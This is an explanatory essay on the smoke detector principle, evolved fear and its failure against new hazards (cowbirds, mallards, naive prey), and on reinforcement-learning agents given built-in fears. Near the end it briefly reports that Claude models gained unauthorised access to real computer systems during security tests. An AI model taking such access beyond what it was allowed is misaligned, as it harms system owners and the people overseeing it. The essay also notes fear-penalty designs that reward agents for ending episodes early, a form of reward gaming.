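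## Evolved alarm rules and how they fail against new hazards

An animal would have little time to eat if it fled from everything unfamiliar, and it would soon die if it waited until it was certain of danger. How cautious it should be depends on what it loses by being cautious and what harm it avoids. Biologists can express this as a simple rule, which also shows more exactly where narrow priors and general uncertainty aversion differ.

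### The smoke detector principle

Suppose an animal hears a noise that may have come from a predator. Running away costs it C units of energy whether or not a predator is there. Staying costs nothing if the noise was harmless, but if it came from a predator, the animal suffers a loss L that running would have prevented. If the probability of a predator is p, staying costs p × L on average, so running is the better choice when

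p > C / L

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse named this the smoke detector principle. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gives the example of an animal that can avoid losing 10,000 calories in a lion attack by using 100 to run away. It should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If the loss is 1,000 times what running uses, the threshold is 0.1%, and the animal should run even from a noise that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless. The same reasoning applies to smoke alarms, as Johnson (2013) points out. A false alarm from burnt toast is a nuisance, but far less serious than missing a fire, which can be fatal.

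L includes only the loss that running prevents. If running saves the animal only half the time, L falls to 500 and the threshold rises to 0.2%.

An earlier paper, Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, uses the same ratio of 1 to 1,000 and concludes that 999 of every 1,000 flights will be false alarms. That is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from predators, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower. Nesse also works through cases in which the loudness of harmless noises and that of dangerous noises each follow a bell curve, with averages two standard deviations apart. In these cases, false alarms make up half of all flights when half of the noises come from predators, and 89% when only one noise in ten does.

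Sharper senses reduce this waste. With the averages four standard deviations apart, the share of alarms that are false falls from 89% to 65%, which Nesse considers a small improvement. His formula implies that the proportion of harmless noises that cause flight also falls, from 91% to about 21%, although he writes that they would cause flight as often as before. This reduction would save an animal a great deal of energy.

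A low threshold does not show whether an animal's caution is specific or general. University of Basel's *From just-so stories to evidence* describes the bias towards false alarms as a design principle that applies to any decision where one kind of error does more harm than the other, and suggests that the adaptations themselves are particular systems, such as one for detecting snakes. Applying the rule requires an estimate of p, and the two accounts of evolved caution differ over how an animal makes that estimate.

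### What a narrow prior adds

On the narrow account, evolution supplies the starting estimate. An animal then updates it with evidence, which is easiest to calculate with odds (the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety):

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the object is dangerous ÷ chance of the evidence if it is safe)

Suppose an animal initially puts the chance of danger at 1% for anything shaped like a snake and at 0.001% for an object unlike any ancestral threat. If its alarm threshold is 0.1%, the snake-like shape alarms it at once, because 1% is ten times the threshold. To calm down, the animal needs evidence that is about ten times more likely if the object is safe than if it is dangerous.

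The estimate for the new object is a hundred times too low to cause alarm. To become alarmed, the animal needs evidence that is about 100 times more likely if the object is dangerous than if it is safe, such as a warning sign that accompanies half of all dangerous objects but only one in 200 safe ones. Two independent signs, each ten times more likely if the object is dangerous, would also be enough. A companion's scream might provide such evidence.

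### A function for fear generalisation

Few objects are exactly like a snake or entirely unlike one. Fear generalisation can therefore be added with a function that lowers the estimate as resemblance declines:

p(d) = b + (s − b) × e^(−d/w)

Here, s is the 1% estimate for a snake, b is the 0.001% estimate for something completely different, and d is how much an object differs from a snake. The width w determines how far the fear spreads. The exponential curve is only a convenient assumption, and a researcher would have to measure the real one.

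| Difference from a snake (d ÷ w) | Estimated probability of danger | Response at a threshold of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Alarm |
| 1 | 0.37% | Alarm |
| 2 | 0.14% | Alarm |
| 3 | 0.051% | None without evidence about 2 times likelier under danger |
| 5 | 0.0077% | None without evidence about 13 times likelier |
| 10 | 0.0010% | None without evidence about 96 times likelier |

Alarm stops at a difference of about 2.3 widths (w). An animal with a large w flees from sticks and hoses, while one with a small w doesn't flee from a snake with an unusual shape. Once w and the measure of difference are fixed, the function provides the rule missing from Dorfman's model of neophobia.

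### A rule that penalises uncertainty

The smoke detector principle alone does not produce a general aversion to uncertainty, because under it only the average probability of danger matters in a single decision. If predators attack on 0.05% of visits to one path, and the rate on an unexplored path is equally likely to be zero or 0.1%, both paths carry an average risk of 0.05% and the rule treats them alike. An animal that dislikes uncertainty itself would prefer the familiar path.

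A simple way to represent this is to add a penalty that shrinks with experience. The animal now takes defensive action when

p + k / (n + 1) > C / L

where n is the number of harmless encounters it has had with that kind of object and k is the strength of its aversion. If k is 1%, an unfamiliar object with a 0.001% chance of being dangerous scores 1.001% and causes alarm. The animal avoids it for the first ten encounters and ignores it from the eleventh.

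To compare the two rules after safe experience, suppose that a dangerous object harms an animal that ignores it one time in ten, and that the loss of 1,000 is the average over all such encounters, including the harmless ones. Each harmless encounter then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9. After ten of them, the estimated probability that a snake-like shape is dangerous has fallen only from 1% to 0.35%, and it drops below the threshold only after 22. The table assumes that the animal with the uncertainty penalty has no special prior about snakes.

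| Object | Narrow prior | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar snake-like shape | Alarm | Alarm |
| Snake-like shape after ten harmless encounters | Alarm | No alarm |
| Unfamiliar block | No alarm | Alarm |
| Block after ten harmless encounters | No alarm | No alarm |

The rules produce the same behaviour towards strange snakes and familiar blocks, so a researcher cannot tell which rule an animal follows from its response to either. An experimenter could separate the rules by raising animals without snakes, letting half of them meet a harmless model snake ten times and the other half a block of the same size, and then testing every animal with both. Earlier experiments covered only parts of this design. Ground squirrels that had never met a snake reacted more strongly to one than to a rat in a moving bag, which fits a narrow prior. Newly caught damselfish, however, feared even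 the smell of almonds, which fits a penalty.

Even this design could not show that an animal dislikes uncertainty, because one that starts by assuming a 0.2% risk from everything unfamiliar would also flee from a new block. To rule that out, an experimenter would need two signals that are equally dangerous on average, one more familiar than the other. A blue light might come before a puff of air on 10 of 100 occasions and a green light on 1 of 10. If new lights have carried the same one-in-ten risk throughout the animal's life, it should expect a puff equally often after either light, and should avoid the green one more only if it penalises uncertainty.

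### The cost of avoiding everything

With the numbers above, avoiding every new object is a poor strategy. Suppose an animal meets 10,000 new objects in its life, each with a 0.001% chance of being dangerous. The animal loses 10,000 by avoiding them all and prevents an average loss of only 100. If it instead avoids 100 snake-like shapes, it loses 100 and prevents an average loss of 1,000. Selection can therefore favour a specific expectation about snakes if snakes remain a danger for many generations.

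Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, modelled how unnecessary caution can harm animals. In each period, an animal either hides and loses a unit of energy or feeds and gains one, and it reproduces once it has enough. It chooses based on the strength of a danger signal, which averages 0 in safe conditions and 2 near a predator. Trimmer and colleagues then introduced a harmless species, such as ecotourists, whose signal could fall anywhere between those two values.

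The harmless newcomers shortened the animals' lives, even though they never attacked and the animals never starved. Animals that had repeatedly hidden from them ran low on energy and had to feed when real predators were about. In one example where newcomers were common, reproduction fell by about 75%. Letting the animals evolve new alarm thresholds helped little, and reproduction stayed more than 60% below its original level. In this model at least, the animals would have gained much more from learning to tell newcomers from predators than from adjusting their general level of caution.

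General wariness benefits an animal when new things are dangerous often enough. At a threshold of 0.1%, an animal should avoid every unfamiliar object if more than one in 1,000 is dangerous. A young fish arriving on a reef full of predators it has never met may face that level of danger. Wariness also benefits an animal that loses little by being wary, for example because it is well fed and has a burrow close by.

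Greater danger does not always justify more caution. The smoke detector principle applies to each decision separately, but an animal that hides must still find food later. In a second model from *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) increased the chance of a predator in every period from 5% to 10% and then to 20%. The best policy became bolder with each increase, because waiting only postponed the risk and used up energy. Hiding is better when the danger is likely to pass soon.

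When Trimmer and colleagues added a risk that hiding could not prevent, such as disease, the best policy became more cautious as predators went from rare to fairly common, then bolder as predators became very common. Selection should therefore favour general wariness most strongly when danger is serious but temporary. This may be why several fish species become wary of new smells after a few dangerous days and later lose that wariness.

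### Cowbirds and fast vehicles

A well-chosen alarm threshold helps an animal little if it acts too late. In *Speed kills*, DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2015) tested how birds time their escape by showing brown-headed cowbirds a video of a pickup truck driving straight at them. They caught male cowbirds in Ohio and placed them in groups of three in a chamber with a large screen as one wall. In the video, the truck started 1.25 km away and approached at a speed between 60 and 360 km/h. Each group saw only one approach, so the birds could not get used to it.

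The cowbirds fled when the truck seemed to be about 28 metres away (the median), and this distance did not change reliably with speed. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), that left them 28 ÷ 16.7 = 1.68 seconds before the truck arrived. In a separate test, cowbirds needed 0.8 seconds to travel three metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane.

| Speed | Time left at 28 metres | Time to spare after a 0.8-second escape | Distance at which a bird must flee |
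|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 1.68 s | 0.88 s | 13 m |
| 120 km/h | 0.84 s | 0.04 s | 27 m |
| 240 km/h | 0.42 s | None (0.38 s too late) | 53 m |

A bird that always flees at 28 metres can escape a vehicle approaching at up to about 126 km/h. Many highway cars go about that fast, and large jets take off and land at around 240 km/h. A fixed distance works well against predators that approach at similar speeds, because it gives the bird about the same amount of time to escape each one. Fleeing at 53 metres would save the bird from a jet, but the bird would then also take off more than three seconds before a car at 60 km/h arrived.

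The last row of the table is a simplification, because the fixed-distance pattern held only below 180 km/h. At 180 and 210 km/h, DeVault and colleagues found no clear rule. They suggest the truck came too fast for the birds to assess it. The time between a bird's first sign of alertness and its escape fell by 91% between 60 and 360 km/h. The videos were also silent. In earlier outdoor experiments with a real vehicle, cowbirds fled when it was about 36 metres away. That distance would keep them safe at speeds up to about 162 km/h, which is still too low to protect them at an airport.

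The rule may also be partly learned. The cowbirds were wild, and DeVault and colleagues acknowledge that the birds may have learned a suitable distance from slower traffic. In that case, the failure would come from that experience as well as from evolution.

### Mallards and pigeons

Mallards may do even worse than cowbirds. In *Inefficacy of mallard flight responses to approaching vehicles*, Guenin (2024) tested farm-raised ducks that had probably never seen a moving vehicle. Of 95 that watched a truck approach on video, only 48 tried to flee. Others faced a real truck on a closed road. They fled when it was about 83 metres away on average if it approached at 40 km/h, but only about 30 metres away at 60 km/h. The shorter distance and the higher speed should both leave the ducks less time to escape.

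That result is tentative. The effect of speed was significant, but the statistical model it came from was not significant overall, and speed made no reliable difference to flight distance in the video trials. The ducks may also have been distracted, because handlers had just released them from dark carriers onto an open road. The proportion of ducks that fled with more than a second to spare fell from 56% at 40 km/h to 15% at 60 km/h, but speed did not reliably affect whether a duck was out of the truck's path in time.

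Many ducks did nothing, which is a problem for general uncertainty aversion. A truck with bright lights was probably as unfamiliar as anything they had met, and Guenin notes that captive-raised birds tend to be especially neophobic. But staying still may have been cautious, since ducks sometimes hide from predators by not moving.

DeVault, Seamans and colleagues (2017), in *Can experience reduce collisions between birds and vehicles?*, tested whether experience with traffic helps birds avoid vehicles, using farm-raised pigeons that had never seen moving traffic. Over four weeks, a truck drove past two groups 32 times, within two metres of their cages, at 60 km/h for one group and 120 km/h for the other. A third group heard the truck but could not see it. The researchers then showed 90 of the pigeons a video of the truck coming straight at them at 120 or 240 km/h.

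The pigeons that had watched the truck go past let it come closer than the inexperienced ones did, and only one of the 90 fled in time. The experienced birds had correctly learned that the truck missed them every time, but this misled them once it was heading at them. In the alarm rule, each harmless pass lowers p and would also reduce any penalty for uncertainty. Safe experience can therefore weaken both kinds of caution when a hazard is usually harmless but occasionally fatal.

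Wild birds may learn more useful lessons. DeVault and colleagues cite a study in which European birds fled from cars at greater distances on roads with higher speed limits, regardless of the individual car's speed. Older, more experienced Florida scrub-jays are less likely to die on roads. The jays may have learned to avoid cars, or traffic may already have killed the less cautious ones.

### Prey that do not recognise a new predator

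Introduced predators also test how animals respond to new hazards. The naive prey hypothesis holds that native animals suffer heavy losses to introduced predators because they have no evolutionary history with them and defend themselves badly. *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* reports weaker defences and lower survival in such prey. Hollander and Bourdeau (2016), in *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues*, found that prey also adjust their traits less in response to signs of non-native predators. These adjustments can be physical. For example, water fleas grow protective helmets if they detect chemicals from predators early in life.

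Some prey defend themselves well against predators they have never met, while others do not. *Predator-prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010) attributes the difference partly to whether prey rely on general or specific cues. A fish that reacts to chemicals from any wounded neighbour can detect an attack by an unfamiliar predator, but it will also react when it is in no danger. A fish that reacts only to the smell of a particular predator wastes less effort but may fail to detect a new predator.

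Resemblance also matters, as the generalisation function predicts. In a model from *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* (Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih, 2019), prey responded poorly to introduced predators that did not look much like familiar ones. A history with many kinds of predator often helped, though in some conditions it made responses worse. Prey that had evolved where predators were easy to tell from harmless animals could be especially vulnerable, because their ability to discriminate helped only while the predators stayed the same.

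Naivety need not last. Some wild marsupials in Australia have come to recognise introduced predators and respond to them effectively.

### Failing to notice danger and responding wrongly

An animal can fail against a new hazard by not registering the danger, or by registering it and responding wrongly. Carthey and Blumstein (2018) make a similar distinction when they try to predict whether prey will respond to a predator and how effectively. Under the alarm rule, an animal fails to register a danger when its estimate of p stays below the threshold. A stronger prior, a wider generalisation function or a penalty for uncertainty could correct this, but would not help an animal that responds wrongly once its alarm goes off.

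Animals can miss a danger because they don't sense it or because they don't interpret it as a danger. Pollution can mask the cues of a familiar predator, so that prey fail to detect an animal they would normally flee (Guiden, 2019). Prey may also see an introduced predator clearly without treating it as dangerous.

A response that fails against one threat would often work against another. DeVault and colleagues mention deer that freeze in front of cars and turtles that withdraw into their shells on the road. Nesse gives a medical example. When a failing heart pumps too little blood, the kidneys retain fluid, which makes the condition worse. Retaining fluid would help if dehydration were causing the low blood flow, as it usually was for human ancestors.

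We can tell the two failures apart in the cowbirds because DeVault and colleagues recorded both when the birds became alert and when they fled. The median alert distance was about 43 metres. At 120 km/h, the truck covers that distance in 1.3 seconds, so a bird that fled as soon as it became alert would have escaped easily. The birds lost that margin by waiting until the truck was 28 metres away. At 240 km/h, 43 metres leaves only 0.65 seconds, which is too little even for a bird that flees at once. The truck should have been visible from the start, so the birds probably saw it long before they treated it as a threat.

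Making vehicles more conspicuous can help with late detection. In *Lights tuned to the avian eye result in early detection and escape*, Lunn, Blackwell and colleagues found that birds detected and fled an approaching aircraft sooner when its lights suited their vision. But lights do not always reduce the risk of a collision. In *A fine-grained behavior-based approach to estimating the probability of collision*, Lunn, Blackwell and Fernández-Juricic modelled that risk mathematically for a small drone flying at Canada geese. When the drone descended towards the geese, steady lights reduced the estimated risk by 34% and pulsing lights by 37%. When it flew level, steady lights increased the estimated risk by 10% and pulsing lights by 25%. The distance at which a goose fled affected the risk most, followed by the direction in which it fled.

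## Reinforcement-learning agents with built-in fears

A bird that dies under a truck never learns that it should have fled sooner. Computer programs that learn by trial and error face a similar problem, and some researchers have tried to solve it by giving the programs something like evolved fear.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation (its state), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its policy (its way of choosing actions) to collect more reward. It must also explore, often by acting at random some of the time, to find out what untried actions do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a real drone cannot explore by crashing thousands of times. A simulated drone can, but it may learn little from a crash. If a fatal state ends the episode with a reward of zero, the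 agent receives the same reward as after an uneventful step. Unless it has already found rewards elsewhere, it has no evidence that it has lost anything.

Some events are so harmful that an agent must avoid them without ever having experienced one. The blog post *learning with catastrophes* argues that ordinary machine learning usually cannot do this reliably without strong statistical assumptions. A built-in fear might supply the knowledge the agent lacks, as it seems to for young ground squirrels that have never met a snake. But if particular hazards shaped the fear, it may not protect the agent from others. A good test would therefore include a kind of hazard that was absent from training.

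### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied agents that kept forgetting dangers that had killed them many times. The agents used a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns from stored experience to estimate how much reward will follow each action. As an agent gets better at avoiding a danger, fewer of its stored experiences include it, so the network eventually forgets the danger and the agent drifts back towards it. A larger penalty for dying does not help, because the network forgets that too.

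Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it on a list of dangerous states. The number of states it records is called the fear radius. Earlier states from the same episode go on a list of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from the two lists and learns to output F, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that a catastrophe is near. The program then subtracts this fear from the value that the first network is learning to predict:

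target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here r is the reward the agent has received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated future reward if it takes the best next action, a′. The fear factor λ sets how much the fear counts. The formula leaves out the usual discount on later rewards. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 now and 5 later. Without fear it is worth 6, but if λ is 40 and F is 0.1, it is worth 2.

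Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states makes the fear model overestimate danger. If only one state in 100 is dangerous, a state equally typical of safe and dangerous states has a 1% chance of being dangerous, but the model will estimate about 50%. The smoke detector principle would favour some such bias, though Lipton and colleagues do not give this as a reason for the design.

Lipton and colleagues first tested the agents on a simulated hill, where the reward rises with height but an agent that goes too far falls off. The ordinary agent quickly learned to stay safe, but then lapsed into always climbing. All the agents with the fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, a fear radius of five steps sometimes failed because the pole was already beyond saving five steps before it fell, so they used a radius of 20. The cowbirds that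 let a fast truck come within 28 metres likewise reacted too late.

The fear model also helped in three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Freeway, the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed, while the fearful one learned to cross the road. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored more and died less often. In Seaquest, it scored more but died about as often.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λ × ε, where λ is the fear factor, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time. For an ε of 1%, this limit is 0.005 with the fear factor of 0.5 from the Atari games, but 0.4 with the factor of 40 from the hill. The guarantee is therefore weak for tasks that must be done close to danger, such as their example of a robot barber, for which a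 disastrous shave is only slightly closer than the best one.

The model learns this fear from catastrophes that the agent has already suffered. Only the ability to recognise a catastrophe after it happens is built in. Lipton and colleagues did not test the agents on other kinds of hazard, and they borrow little from biology beyond the word "fear". In biological terms, their agents have a learned fear that resists extinction. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a similar method, which stores unsafe states in a "flashbulb memory" and penalises the agent for entering states that resemble them.

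### Instincts that evolve in simulation

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, came closer to an innate fear. Their agent has two neural networks, a learner that changes during the agent's life and an instinct that does not. The instinct outputs an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1 that determines how much control the learner keeps:

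final action = m × learner's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

When m is 1, the learner has full control, and when it is 0, the instinct does. The two-dimensional agent has a separate m for each direction of movement.

The instinct evolves by simulated natural selection. Each generation has 480 agents, and each agent practises reaching four goals in turn, with 2,000 steps for each goal, for a total of 3.84 million steps per generation. The program scores the agents on how close they come to the goals and how well they avoid hazards, then copies the best tenth with small random changes. Nothing an agent learns during its life passes to its offspring. Because the hazards are simulated, unsafe agents can fail harmlessly.

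The agents moved around a small square with four forbidden zones, which they could detect with eight range-finders. They could not see the goal and had to find it using a reward that rose as they got closer. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. A distance score closer to zero is better, and a violation is a step inside a forbidden zone.

| Agent | Distance score | Violations while learning |
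|---|---|---|
| Evolved learner and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved learner without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary learner, not evolved | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved pair with the instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with a random learner | −13.7 | 33.4 |

The agents that evolved without an instinct were just as safe, but they often failed to reach the goals. The instinct therefore mainly helped by letting agents explore without giving up safety or the task. But when there were no forbidden zones, agents with an instinct took more generations to evolve good performance. The instinct protected a random learner much less well than the learner it had evolved with.

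The experiment did not test unfamiliar hazards. Grbic and Risi assumed that the forbidden zones would be the same in every task, and in the final test they gave the agents the same four goals used during evolution.

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, replaced the expensive evolution with two stages of ordinary training. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from the AI company OpenAI. In the first stage, a learner practised reaching a green cylinder with no hazards present. In the second, they froze the learner, added 24 hazard zones and trained only the instinct. The instinct now also received the learner's proposed action, so that it could judge what an unfamiliar learner was about to do. Its reward was

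(1 − 100h) × m × progress × 15

where h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise, and progress is how much closer the agent has moved to the cylinder. In safe areas, the instinct earns most by leaving the learner in control. If the learner enters a hazard zone on its way to the cylinder, the first factor becomes −99 and the reward turns into a large penalty. The formula has an odd side effect, however: an agent that enters a zone while moving away from the cylinder earns a positive reward, because the two minus signs cancel.

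Grbic and Risi then paired the finished instinct with untrained learners on two new tasks. In one, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In the other, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. They compared these agents with one that learned from scratch and one that had trained on the cylinder task with hazards but had no separate instinct. Over ten training runs on each task, the agents with an instinct collided with hazards far less than either comparison agent. On the button task, they had a median of 608 collisions in about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one per 106 episodes.

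Agents with an instinct moved more carefully and scored slightly lower on the button task, but their median score on the box task was similar to that of agents without one. They sometimes got stuck because hazards blocked the way to the correct button.

The tasks and the positions of the hazards were new, but the hazards were of the same kind. The agent also had 16 sensors that detected only hazards, so the instinct had learned how to avoid whatever those sensors detected, without needing to distinguish dangerous objects from safe ones. It could not have responded to a new kind of hazard that the sensors did not detect.

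Both papers cite the infant pupil study *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* as evidence that infants have a "congenital" fear of spiders and snakes. Wider pupils show arousal, which is not necessarily fear, and the results for snakes were inconsistent. Grbic and Risi's other example, that rats avoid a chemical in carnivores' urine without learning to, supports their argument better. Grbic and Risi also say that experience does not modify instincts, but according to the non-associative account, even innate fears fade through safe encounters. Their instinct network cannot lose a fear this way.

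### Fear learned from a demonstrator

A robot could also learn about fatal states from others, much as laboratory-reared monkeys learned to fear snakes. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried this in a simulated environment called Sidewalk. The agent has to find a goal while seeing only part of its surroundings. A fatal mistake ends the episode without a penalty.

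The researchers gave the agent 38 short sequences of images in which a demonstrator approached the fatal boundary within three actions, and 38 in which it moved in other directions. A neural network with an external memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. As the agent explored, the network compared the agent's three most recent views with the stored sequences and estimated the probability that the agent was repeating the dangerous behaviour. If this probability exceeded an alarm threshold, the agent received a penalty proportional to the probability. The agent could learn about the danger without dying first, and without knowing the demonstrator's rewards.

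The same group repeated the experiment with 26 dangerous sequences in a follow-up paper, *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the average number of steps per episode in both papers, out of a maximum of 150. Each average is based on five runs.

| Agent | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 116.9 |
| Penalty based on single images | 60.8 | 44.3 |
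| Stored sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 126.4 |
| Stored sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 142.2 |
| Stored sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 133.8 |

The middle threshold worked best both times. In 2026 its advantage over the agent without fear was statistically reliable, but the low threshold's advantage was not. The high threshold was erratic, and one or two of its five runs failed badly when the 2026 agents learned only from the fear penalty.

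The agents survived longer but hardly ever reached the goal. Their average task reward was close to zero in both papers, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that started from a known good policy. The 2025 abstract describes an agent "able to solve" such environments, but the successor paper acknowledges that the agent does not solve Sidewalk. The Sidewalk results also can't be used to measure how much the fear reduces task performance, because agents without the fear earned nothing either.

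In the 2025 paper, Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent worry about many things. They cite evidence that patients store irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. In one run with a threshold of 0.25, the agent retreated to a place where nothing triggered the penalty. But the agents with the lowest threshold did not survive longest, which they should have if a lower threshold always made agents more cautious. The paper also reports in one place that low-threshold agents found the goal consistently, but in another that they found it less often.

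An agent that fears too many things may have either a low threshold for alarm or a broad idea of what is dangerous, so its behaviour could not identify over-generalisation. If fear generalises along an exponential curve and the agent's estimate of danger is 1% for a snake, cutting the threshold from 0.1% to 0.01% roughly doubles how much an object can differ from a snake and still cause alarm. Doubling the width of the curve would have almost the same effect. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a more direct counterpart of over-generalisation, in which a simulated planner that has met with disaster also avoids good plans that are superficially similar.

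In 2026, Sanchez and colleagues give yet another explanation of the low threshold, suggesting that it triggered the penalty too rarely to change the agent's behaviour. But their formula applies the penalty whenever the probability exceeds the threshold, so for the same behaviour a lower threshold can only trigger it more often.

Some of the group's biological claims are also doubtful. According to the 2025 paper, people cannot consciously stop a fear from forming or extinguishing, but in the experiments by Luck and colleagues, telling volunteers that the shocks were over reduced their learned responses. Both papers model a child that fully trusts its parent, and the later paper cites a study in which children learned fear from a parent but not from a stranger. Rhesus monkeys, however, learned to fear snakes from monkeys they did not know.

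The agents' learning is also less selective than the monkeys', because nothing in this design makes one danger easier to learn than another. Children likewise learned to fear flowers as readily as snakes. The agents met only the hazard that the demonstrator had shown them, so neither paper tests whether the fear extends to other hazards.

### Fear in simulated driving

The 2026 paper also used a car-racing game, in which the ordinary agent, which had no built-in fear, did earn rewards. The researchers changed the game so that touching the grass ended the episode without a penalty. Agents trained to fear sequences that led onto the grass lasted 18–25 steps, compared with 33 for the ordinary agent, and earned 39–59% less reward. Agents that received a bonus for resembling a driver in the centre of the lane lasted 81–88 steps, but they also earned less than the ordinary agent because they drove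 cautiously.

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that avoidance does not suit this task, because it penalises agents for being near the boundary of a track they must stay on. A simpler explanation may be that there was no penalty for dying. They give this explanation themselves for the single-image penalty in Sidewalk, which punished the agent at every step. If the fear penalty is 0.5 per step, an agent that survives for 150 steps receives a total penalty of 75, while one that dies after ten receives only 5, so an agent will tend to learn to end the episode early. Evolved fear does not have this flaw, because an animal that escapes fear by dying has no more offspring.

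The racing agents also could not unlearn a fear. The memory network was fixed once the agent began to practise, so it kept penalising a stored behaviour even if the behaviour proved harmless. Sanchez and colleagues expect the task reward to outweigh such a mistaken fear eventually, but acknowledge that the fear persists.

In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to make a driving agent's fear depend on what nearby vehicles are likely to do. They criticise an earlier fear-based system, FNI-RL, for assigning fear to a state without considering what will follow from an action. With FNI-RL, a car ahead that is about to turn could cause no more fear than one going straight. Their system predicts the next few movements of the surrounding vehicles and calculates fear from these predictions. If the fear is mild, the agent uses a policy that weighs each action's long-term reward against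 the fear it is expected to cause. If the fear is strong, a second policy chooses an immediate defensive action, such as braking.

Rong and colleagues report that the system completed more drives than existing methods, took less time, and coped better with a series of intersections of varying complexity, so greater caution did not seem to slow it down. But the intersections varied the traffic and did not introduce a clearly different kind of danger. The biological model also matches real brains only loosely. In their account, the amygdala releases norepinephrine to signal nervousness and serotonin to signal calm. In fact, cells in the brainstem produce most of both chemicals, the amygdala mainly receives them, and neither chemical simply signals nervousness or calm.

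A driving agent called SAGE includes the uncertainty of its own predictions in its fear signal, so an unfamiliar situation can raise that signal even when the agent predicts no particular harm. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAGE improved safety on new routes and when pedestrians were hidden from view. Its fear is partly a general aversion to uncertainty, unlike the fear of agents that respond only to what resembles a known danger.

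## What evolutionary mismatch implies for caution in AI

Most agents with built-in fears learn about particular hazards and have little protection against others. Evolutionary mismatch suggests that this could be a general problem for designers who take evolved fear as their model. Nobody proposes to make chatbots afraid of snakes. The argument concerns the method of building in expectations about particular dangers, and it runs as follows:

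1. Evolved caution works well where the same hazards recur over many generations.
2. AI systems meet hazards that have no such history.
3. Copying the content of evolved caution, meaning its narrow priors, therefore leaves the new hazards uncovered.

The conclusion follows only if evolution can provide nothing but narrow priors, designers can't update those priors quickly, and a prior about old hazards doesn't extend to new ones. All three assumptions are open to challenge.

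### How evolution copes with the unforeseen

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that evolution handles unforeseen situations far better than machine learning does. One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The mussels faced conditions very different from those they had evolved in, yet they spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

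Lehman and colleagues call evolution's method diversify-and-filter. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and those that can't survive the conditions that arise die out. Machine learning mostly relies on anticipate-and-train, in which designers train a single policy on the problems they can foresee and then release it. Lehman and colleagues warn that training hard against foreseen risks can even make an agent more brittle when something else goes wrong.

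The mussels are weaker evidence than they seem. The native species they displaced had also evolved, yet coped badly with the newcomer. People also notice successful invaders more than species that arrived and died. Evolution's robustness comes largely from the variety of life rather than any one animal's foresight, and it involves a great many deaths. A company can accept such losses in a simulation, but not with agents that control real equipment.

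However, individual animals have some defence against unforeseen hazards. Damselfish that fear the smell of almonds, for example, are not relying on a narrow prior. The premise about recurring hazards is therefore true of specific fears but not of evolved caution as a whole.

### How quickly designers can revise a prior

California ground squirrels still recognise snakes at sites that may have had none for 300,000 years. AI developers, by contrast, can respond to a change in hazards within months by adding examples to a system's training or cases to its tests.

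But somebody has to notice the hazard first. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company's pre-release tests had not covered the situation, and it has since added tests that do. It disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 but did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. This revision was much faster than natural selection, but it still came after the harm. Revision works for hazards that developers can detect and survive, but it does not protect against a catastrophic first encounter.

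### What a genome can specify

Copying the content of evolved fears also assumes that evolution specified that content in detail. The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, doubts this for most human fears and values. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. A neural network will probably learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can know beforehand which circuits will represent it, so engineers can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI for it.

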